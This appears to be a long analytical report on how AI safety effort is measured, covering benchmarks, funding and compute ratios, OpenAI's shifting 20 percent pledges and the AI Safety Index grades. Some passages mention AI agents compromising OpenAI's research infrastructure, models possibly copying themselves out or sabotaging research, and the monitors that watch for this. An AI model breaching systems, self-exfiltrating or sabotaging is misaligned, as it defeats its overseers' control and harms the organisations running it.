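In the broadest test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that benchmarks for ethics and some other safety concepts were more closely related to capability than to one another. Benchmarks with the same safety label also often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because words like "bias" cover several things. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared concept did. These patterns held for models from both before and after October 2024.

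In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety result, a part of the BBQ bias test that mostly measures question answering. Desai and colleagues later supported this criticism, finding that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other bias tests. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

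None of these studies tested papers, so their findings apply to the tracker only roughly. The human-preference and oversight benchmarks were among those that followed capability closely, and the matching subjects in the tracker, alignment training and scalable oversight, total 621 papers. Even if all 621 were really capabilities research and all came out in 2026, which would make the recent rise look as weak as possible, that year would still have 378 safety papers. That is 3.2 percent of the total, twice the share in 2023 and more than nine times the share in 2019. The calculation leaves out adversarial robustness, where results on older tests followed capability but results on newer attacks did not. It also leaves out interpretability, the tracker's largest subject, because Ren and colleagues found no well-established interpretability benchmarks to test.

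## Measuring money and computing power

Counting people gives a trainee the same weight as a senior engineer at Anthropic, and counting papers gives a pen-and-paper proof the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips. Money is a common unit for all of these. But few organisations report what they spend on safety, and the largest sums in the news are pledges of money that mostly hasn't reached researchers yet.

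A donor may announce a sum one year, approve grants from it the next and pay them out over several more. Lists of grants usually show the whole amount at the date of approval, so a single large grant can make funding appear to rise and then fall sharply. A grant's purpose may also be unclear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy approved $30 million for OpenAI over three years and listed the grant under risks from advanced AI. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, so anyone adding up safety philanthropy has to decide whether to include the $30 million.

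### Donors, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the most common philanthropic funder of the papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to award about $40 million within five months. Smaller donors include the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Because so much of the money comes from one foundation, a shift in its plans can change the total for the whole field.

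Governments fund safety mostly through public institutes. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but this was start-up money rather than a yearly budget. The institute also works on criminal misuse of AI, which might not count as safety under a strict version of the narrow definition.

Companies probably spend more on safety than donors and governments combined, but they publish the least about what they spend. The best chance of a spending figure came when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to safety and responsibility. The filing lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*,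 and the first is that the company's models have behaved in ways nobody intended.

The three main costs in Anthropic's accounts are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research is not listed separately and presumably falls within research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out how the company used its computing power in the first half of 2026. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, about $2.4 billion went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool for all its work and does not disclose how it divides them.

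That $5.93 billion includes the compute for Anthropic's alignment and interpretability experiments. Each percentage point is about $59 million over six months, more than Open Philanthropy planned to award in its whole 2025 programme. Outsiders who can't tell whether the experiments' share is 1 percent or 10 percent therefore know very little about total spending on AI safety, even if they have added up the grants carefully.

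In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He attributes this to the company's wish to sound as much like a normal business as possible, which seems right. A prospectus is written for investors, who may not like reading about spending that earns nothing, so the lack of a prominent safety budget there is weak evidence that the budget is small.

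Some of the cost of safety would not appear in a budget. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of safety measures that Anthropic had taken at its own expense, and Mowshowitz reprinted the list. Anthropic had its first models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei thinks the delay probably lost it a good part of its several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons also block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their own looser filters to biologists. These are lost sales, and nobody outside the company can check how large they were. Companies have a reason to overstate such losses. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases.

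### The two largest gifts

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects*, the money is meant for open health datasets, medical research and technical defences that make AI systems safer and more reliable. If half of it went to safety, that would far exceed everything donors have ever given to the field. But the Foundation announced a single sum for both areas, and curing diseases is expensive, so safety's share could be much smaller.

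In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, with part of this counting toward the $25 billion. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026), an Associated Press story, treats the pledge as a major change in OpenAI's philanthropy. At $1 billion a year the full commitment would take 25 years, though the Foundation says it is still building up. If the four areas shared $1 billion equally, AI resilience would receive $250 million in the first year. But the announcement doesn't promise equal shares, and resilience is broader than safety because it also includes preparing society for AI.

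The Foundation had made few grants until then. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* found in the Foundation's tax filings that it gave away $7.6 million in 2024. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, that fund, its first large programme since, awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million in a second wave. None of that $50 million was for AI safety in the narrow sense. The Foundation has committed another $50 million to the same fund for 2026. The best-documented grants went to local charities, though a reader who sees "$25 billion" and "AI resilience" in one headline could easily suppose the money is already paying for alignment research.

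On October 18, 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* gives the main terms. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed, and the fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, including the fund, the founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their own stock, and a program that matches employees' donations. The founders' pledges are not binding, according to Mint.

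According to the prospectus, the fund holds 846,840,960 shares, which would be worth about $63 billion at the $74 listing price that Mint's article assumes. That value will change with the share price, and the gift provides no money to spend until someone sells shares or borrows against them. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, which is a company, so it has not given the shares to an independent charity.

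Amodei counts the gift among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety, but the uses Anthropic has named so far don't fit that description very well. They are donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help with AI's effects on jobs, for which the company had already committed $200 million. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic has announced no budgets, beneficiaries or timetable, and that it will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the business because that work has commercial value as well as public benefits. The fund could still give money to outside safety nonprofits, but none of the $63 billion is reserved for them.

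### What the spending ratios divide

Campaigners usually quote these sums as a ratio, such as the claim that the world spends 2,000 dollars on making AI more powerful for every dollar on making it safe. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has repeated this figure in interviews and credits it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Harris gives no year for the ratio and does not list what counts on either side, so it is unclear whether "making AI more powerful" includes the concrete for a data centre, or whether "making AI safe" includes the salary of an OpenAI engineer who builds filters.

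Estimates of safety spending depend heavily on what they include. The smallest reasonable figure counts only groups funded mainly by donations. McAleese's 2025 lists include about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, or roughly 950 without the AI companies' staff and the British institute's 50 people. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, including office and overheads, the total is $190 million a year. A different assumed cost per person would change the total proportionally.

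A broader estimate includes the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. At an assumed cost of $1 million each, they add $373 million, bringing the total to $563 million.

For the other side of the comparison, the narrower measure is what the same four companies spend on compute for research. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion in half a year, which is about $11.9 billion a year. If the other three each spend as much, which is a crude guess, the four together spend about $47 billion a year. The broader measure is the money going into chips, data centres and everything else that AI needs to grow. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year.

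| Safety spending | Against the four companies' research compute ($47 billion) | Against the whole AI build-out ($1.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded groups only ($190 million) | 250 to 1 | 7,400 to 1 |
| Donor-funded groups and company staff ($563 million) | 84 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |

The largest ratio is nearly ninety times the smallest, although all four describe the same industry at about the same time. Harris's 2,000 to 1 is close to one of them, though that doesn't show that Russell worked it out this way. An honest calculation can easily produce a figure of that size, or one below 100.

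Spending on the build-out is the weaker measure of research priorities, because much of it will pay for answering customers' questions, and nobody expects safety researchers to need a matching sum for each new data centre. Aschenbrenner's ratio of 300 to 1 had a similar flaw. But data centres are not only a commercial expense. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and most of the rest went into research, training and internal use.

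The example also leaves out the compute that safety researchers use, because nobody publishes the figures. This is probably its biggest error. If 5 percent of the four companies' research compute went to safety, that would add about $2.4 billion to safety spending, more than four times the estimate for all the people. The ratio of research compute to safety spending would fall from 84 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Salaries are a poor measure of safety spending in an industry where chips cost more than staff. At Anthropic, compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

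Ratios also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute bill tripled between 2024 and 2025. Its spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.93 billion. Comparing this year's safety grants with last year's research budget could therefore make safety look five times better funded than it is. A single decision could change the safety side of the ratio about as much. If Anthropic's fund sold 1 percent of its shares at $74 each and gave the proceeds to safety groups, they would receive about $630 million, over three times what the donor-funded groups in the example spend in a year.

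A ratio can support the size claim if its author states what it includes. It gives little support to the need claim, because a problem that costs $500 million to solve still costs that much after someone builds another data centre.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

A safety team can have plenty of money for salaries and still be unable to do its work, because many experiments require training or running large models. Managers at frontier developers decide who gets chips. OpenAI's researchers, like those at other large technology companies, apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). How a company allocates compute is therefore a fairly direct sign of its priorities. Staff numbers are a less direct sign, because a company can hire safety researchers and then leave them waiting for compute.

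In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute for AI safety when it promised a new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that date. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

Citing people who knew how the team worked, Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the team did not get it and that company leaders turned down its requests for chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. In December 2023 the team published a paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that the shortage of compute held back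 its more ambitious ideas.

Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly after resigning that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Sutskever left at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

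Refusing a safety team compute doesn't by itself show that managers undervalue safety. By early 2026, OpenAI researchers outside language models had the same complaint. Several people close to the company told the Irish Times that these researchers were often denied compute or given too little to test their ideas, and that the teams behind the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E felt neglected. Chips were scarce everywhere, and the work closest to ChatGPT took priority. The superalignment team's case was different because OpenAI had publicly promised it a share of the company's compute.

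The promise was also odd because its size was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's compute has since grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of what the company had in July 2023 would equal about 6 percent of its compute a year later, 1.8 percent after two years and 0.6 percent after three. OpenAI might therefore have kept its promise and still given the team less than 1 percent of its chips. However, "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise more generous.

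The promise also lacked a schedule. It could have meant a fifth of the chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years at 5 percent a year, which is far less. Altman's later version was not tied to a fixed date, but it covered many more activities. "Safety measures" could include testing a chatbot before release or running the filters that block harmful requests, which every large AI company does anyway, whereas the 2023 pledge was for one team working on one research problem.

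### What changed in 2026

OpenAI shifted compute toward safety again in the summer of 2026, this time because of an emergency. On July 20, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran code for its training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. Many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work onto them first.

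OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now look for warning signs inside a model at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and why. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at or above a certain level of ability use tools. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights.

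OpenAI has used the number 20 for three different things in three years. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, used yet another base when he answered complaints about the priority given to ChatGPT.

| Statement | Share of what | What the share pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (July 2023) | Compute secured by that date | The superalignment team's research |
| At least 20 percent (August 2024) | The company's computing resources | Safety measures in general |
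| "The majority" (Chen, early 2026) | The company's compute and investment | Long-term research of every kind |
| Roughly 20 percent (August 2026) | Only the inference that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring |

These figures must be converted to the same base before they can be compared. If a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for the kind of inference it monitors, a 20 percent monitoring overhead takes 6 units, or 6 percent of the total. If it monitors only 10 units, the overhead is 2 percent of the total. OpenAI has not said how much of its compute falls under the monitoring rule, so outsiders cannot convert its 20 percent into a share of the total. The figure therefore does not show that the company eventually fulfilled its 2023 pledge.

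Monitoring and alignment research also serve different purposes. Monitoring catches models that misbehave today, and its cost rises automatically as a company runs more models. Spending on alignment research doesn't, so a company could spend heavily on monitoring while giving its alignment team no more chips than before. People who worry about systems too clever for any monitor would count only the research, while people who worry about break-ins in the near future would care more about monitoring.

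A company may also report a change in safety's share of compute rather than the share itself, saying, for example, that it has moved 5 percent of its compute from training to safety. This leaves out how much safety had before. If safety had 1 percent, the move would multiply its compute by six, but if it had 20 percent, the increase would be only a quarter. The 5 percent could also refer to all compute or only to the part used for training. The dates matter too, because a temporary move during an emergency does less for safety than a permanent one of the same size.

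OpenAI kept using the chips it took off its training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the compute as having "moved rather than stopped". In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Some of those experiments were surely about safety, given what the company was dealing with that month. But a pause in training frees chips for any research that the new rules allow, including work on making the next model more capable, and we can't tell from the number of experiments how OpenAI divided the chips between safety and capability research.

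## Comparing companies by their safety practices

AI companies mostly don't disclose how much staff, money and compute they devote to safety, but outsiders can check some of their practices, such as whether a company publishes its test results or has a policy to protect employees who report dangers. Several groups compile facts like these into ratings. People who argue that some developers care far less about safety than others usually cite such a rating.

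People comparing companies' safety practices most often cite the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose survey also asked companies for their safety headcounts. The institute publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies, using evidence up to June 3.

### How the index works

The institute's staff first gather facts on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. One indicator is whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release, and another is whether it marks AI-generated images so that people can trace them. Most of the evidence comes from public documents, news reports and benchmark scores. To fill the gaps, the institute sent every company a survey of 35 questions in April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

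Seven unpaid reviewers then read the evidence. Most are computer science professors or AI policy experts, including Stuart Russell, the source of Harris's spending ratio. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well, giving every company a letter from A+ to F against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies against one another. Reviewers also decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0.

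| Company | Home country | Grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
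| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | not graded | |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It had answered the previous survey but skipped this one, and the reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

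Small changes between editions mean little. The institute added two indicators in July, on serious incidents and on military use of AI, and one new reviewer joined the panel, so the two sets of scores don't measure quite the same thing. Letter grades can also exaggerate a change. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C, because the cutoff between the two grades is 2.3. The institute still gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place in its text.

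The lower scores seem noisy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek 0.37. Its score was 1.02 five months later and 0.47 seven months after that. The company's practices could have improved that much and then collapsed, but it seems likelier that the reviewers had little evidence on DeepSeek and judged it differently each time. Anthropic's scores in the same three editions were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66.

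### Checking Anthropic's score

Recalculating Anthropic's overall score from its published area grades gives the wrong number. The last column below shows the average of all nine companies' letter grades in each area.

| Area | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Value | Average of the nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 | 1.28 |
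| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 | 1.23 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 | 1.60 |

Anthropic's six values give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

but the published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. Suppose three reviewers grade an area B, B- and C+. Their average is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.67, which falls just short of a B-, so the table shows a C+. A reader who converts that C+ back into a number gets 2.3 and has lost 0.37 points. The institute calculates the overall score from the unrounded averages, so it loses nothing.

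The institute's scores imply that it rounds down, though it does not say so explicitly. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received, and xAI's 0.65 is almost a D- (0.7) but counts as an F. Rounding down also explains why averaging the letter grades gives too low a result for all nine companies. Mistral's letters average 0.12, for example, but its published score is 0.33, because an F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Anthropic's six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

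Reviewers apply their weights earlier, when they turn the evidence on several indicators into one letter, so the weights don't cause this gap. They do prevent anyone outside the panel from rebuilding an area grade from the evidence. One reviewer may care most about whether a company protects whistleblowers, and another about whether its legal structure lets it put safety before profit. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a published C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half the reviewers gave a B and half a D.

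The six areas, however, all have the same weight, although they have between four and ten indicators each. If a reviewer treated the indicators within an area equally, one indicator in existential safety would determine 1/24 of the overall score and one in information sharing only 1/60. A reader who mainly fears losing control of AI might do better to look only at the grades for existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F.

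### Differences between companies, areas and countries

Companies differ clearly in how they treat employees who want to report a danger. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Meta and Google DeepMind gave the institute some information about theirs or have related policies, such as an anonymous hotline for reporting harassment. The reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable on paper but lowered the company's grade for enforcing an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it. In governance and accountability, the area that includes whistleblowing, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although there are no reports that they retaliated against anyone. Some reviewers counted the lack of reports slightly in their favour, while others thought there was nothing to evaluate.

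Companies do best at information sharing and worst at existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Some of the information that the reviewers reward takes little effort to share. A company can put its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before the user types anything, on a web page in an afternoon. Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a document on model behavior, and xAI has released some system prompts. The other six publish neither.

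A plan for keeping control of a very capable model is much harder to produce. The reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, whose grades of D+ and D mostly reflect their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the subject with the most papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, because "detection is not prevention". That criticism is debatable, since a company that detects a dangerous plan inside a model can switch the model off. But detection helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the agreement of top executives, and OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group.

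Published safety frameworks show the clearest difference between countries. All five American-owned companies in the index have published one, while Mistral and the three Chinese companies have not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Companies outside the United States can also produce frameworks, as G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada have done.

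Nationality predicts a company's overall score poorly. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large, and xAI scored lower than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The European figure comes from Mistral alone. The institute remarks on the contrast between Europe's strict AI rules and Mistral's last place, but one company is weak evidence about a continent. The European figure would be quite different if it included Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

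### What the survey brought out

The survey asked about things that companies rarely put in public documents. One question was whether outside safety tests of new models came before or after "broad internal deployment", which the institute defined as many teams within the company having access for normal use. OpenAI answered that the tests came after. One other company answered "before", although the index's main text describes OpenAI as the only one to disclose the order.

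The order matters because AI companies give new models to their own staff first, often as agents that write and run code on the company's systems. An outside test that finishes shortly before the public release can still protect the public, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in another answer, writing that once a model is good enough at hacking, internal use is itself a risk because the model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI also described a monitoring system that reads everything its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

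The reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. In July, less than seven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI had an emergency over AI agents that had compromised its research infrastructure. Earlier outside tests might not have prevented this. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, the area in which the institute says the company leads, does not reflect the incident, so readers should keep the grade's date in mind.

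The answers also show how much control companies keep over their outside testers. OpenAI said that testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into its safety reports. METR, which has worked with OpenAI on these terms, published its findings after such a review and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what testers found. A company can therefore report truthfully that outsiders tested its model while deciding most of what the public learns about the results.

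### How far to trust the grades

The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Its summary of the index gives "creating reputational pressure" as an aim, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members are prominent researchers who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel would probably grade every company lower than a less worried panel would. The companies' ranking is therefore more reliable than their letter grades, because a strict panel can still tell better safety practices from worse ones.

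The ranking may also be somewhat biased. One indicator rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which disadvantages companies whose leaders sincerely believe the risks are small. Two others reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

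If a reviewer weighted all ten information sharing indicators equally, the last two would count for a fifth of that grade and about a thirtieth of the overall score. Getting an A on both instead of an F would then add about 0.13 points. That is more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but far less than the 1.34-point gap between Anthropic and Meta.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets the same grade as one that does nothing. The institute admits that it often can't tell these cases apart, and that it can't check whether companies' claims are true. It also had to leave out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, which they rarely disclose.

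An index can also miss safety work because of which model it examines. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do at steps toward something dangerous, such as making a virus. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Claude Opus 4.7, the model that the institute examined. The index's conclusion that no company ran uplift trials on its flagship model is therefore correct but omits the earlier work. A company may have a good reason not to repeat an expensive trial for a slightly better model, or it may skip trials too often. Readers can't tell from the index which of these happened.

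The survey makes this problem worse, because the four companies that ignored it (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) also ranked in the bottom four. They might have lost points that their practices would have earned by not responding, and they might also have had little to report. Both probably contributed, but the two effects can't be separated with the available data. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that "we reached out many, many times" to Mistral. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which carries the AFP story, reverses the places of Z.ai and DeepSeek, so it isn't a good source for the ranking.

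Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source work. It releases the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can retrain the models and add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops its customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can't do once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral has neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

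For Chinese companies, state rules take the place of some voluntary commitments. They must register their algorithms with the authorities, pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and label AI-generated content. A company that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its turnover, and it can lose its licence. Chinese companies therefore have less reason to publish pledges, and their absence from voluntary schemes is weak evidence that they neglect safety.

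The institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received some credit for complying with them. The grades suggest that this works to some extent. Both companies got a C- for current harms, compared with Meta's D-. That area includes privacy and the labelling of AI output, which Chinese rules cover. Both got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to build weapons. No binding national rule in China requires those tests. State regulation may therefore excuse the lack of a published privacy pledge, but it doesn't replace the missing tests for severe risks. The reviewers were less generous about existential safety, and one described leaving the matter entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

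### Where other graders agree

Comparing the index with ratings that use different methods gives some idea of how much its results depend on the institute's choices. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Most of the criteria come from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework gets between 0 percent (no mention) and 100 percent on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The scores don't take into account anything else that the companies publish.

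*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed about their main model, such as where the training data came from or how many people use it. Many of these kinds of information have little to do with safety in the narrow sense.

Five companies appear in all three ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework scores | Transparency index, December 2025 |
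|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (for transparency, Google) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all three ratings, but the order of the middle companies changes. The Spearman correlation is 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and each of the other two ratings, and 0.7 between those two. With only five companies, these correlations show broad agreement but can't settle whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI deserves second place.

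The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and its staff used SaferAI's evidence when they prepared that area for the reviewers. The assessments also date from different times. SaferAI's 34 percent is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company weakened its pause commitment in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so some of the scores may have changed.

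The ratings usually disagree because they measure different things. SaferAI rates Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's is worded more vaguely. Other graders, who also count research and test reports, put Google DeepMind well ahead. DeepSeek scores 32 in the transparency index, slightly more than Meta and more than twice xAI's score, but the AI Safety Index ranks it below both. DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it builds its models but very little about how it tests them for danger.

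The transparency index has a problem similar to the survey's. Companies that prepare a report for it score considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the effort those companies put in. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 percent the year before. Anthropic didn't prepare one, so the researchers collected its information themselves. Its score of 46 might have been higher if it had. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in the same year, but the researchers had also made several indicators stricter, so the fall isn't entirely due to companies becoming more secretive.

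All of these ratings rely heavily on documents, but a tracker released in December 2026 looks at how models behave as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between the leading models, with open-weight models doing worst. This fits the low rankings of Mistral and DeepSeek in the AI Safety Index and is evidence against the view that those companies merely do too little paperwork. Customers can still add their own controls to an open model, as Mistral argues, but someone who downloads it to do harm won't add them.

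Stelling and colleagues also judge whether companies could do more in a way that doesn't depend on how strict a grader is. They combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51 percent, compared with 34 percent for Anthropic and 18 percent for the median company. This is better evidence of neglect than a C+ from a worried panel, because at least one competitor has already made each of these commitments. The largest gap is in governance, where the combined best practice scores 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. Closing it would mostly take changes that don't require a scientific breakthrough, such as appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving internal auditors.

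## Checking companies' promises against what they did

Companies can raise most of these ratings by publishing promises, which are easy to keep until they get in the way of the business. Anthropic earned its top place in SaferAI's scores partly with a policy that it weakened nine months later. Judging how much a company cares about safety also requires looking at what it did when keeping its promises would have hurt its business.

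Five questions work for any safety promise:

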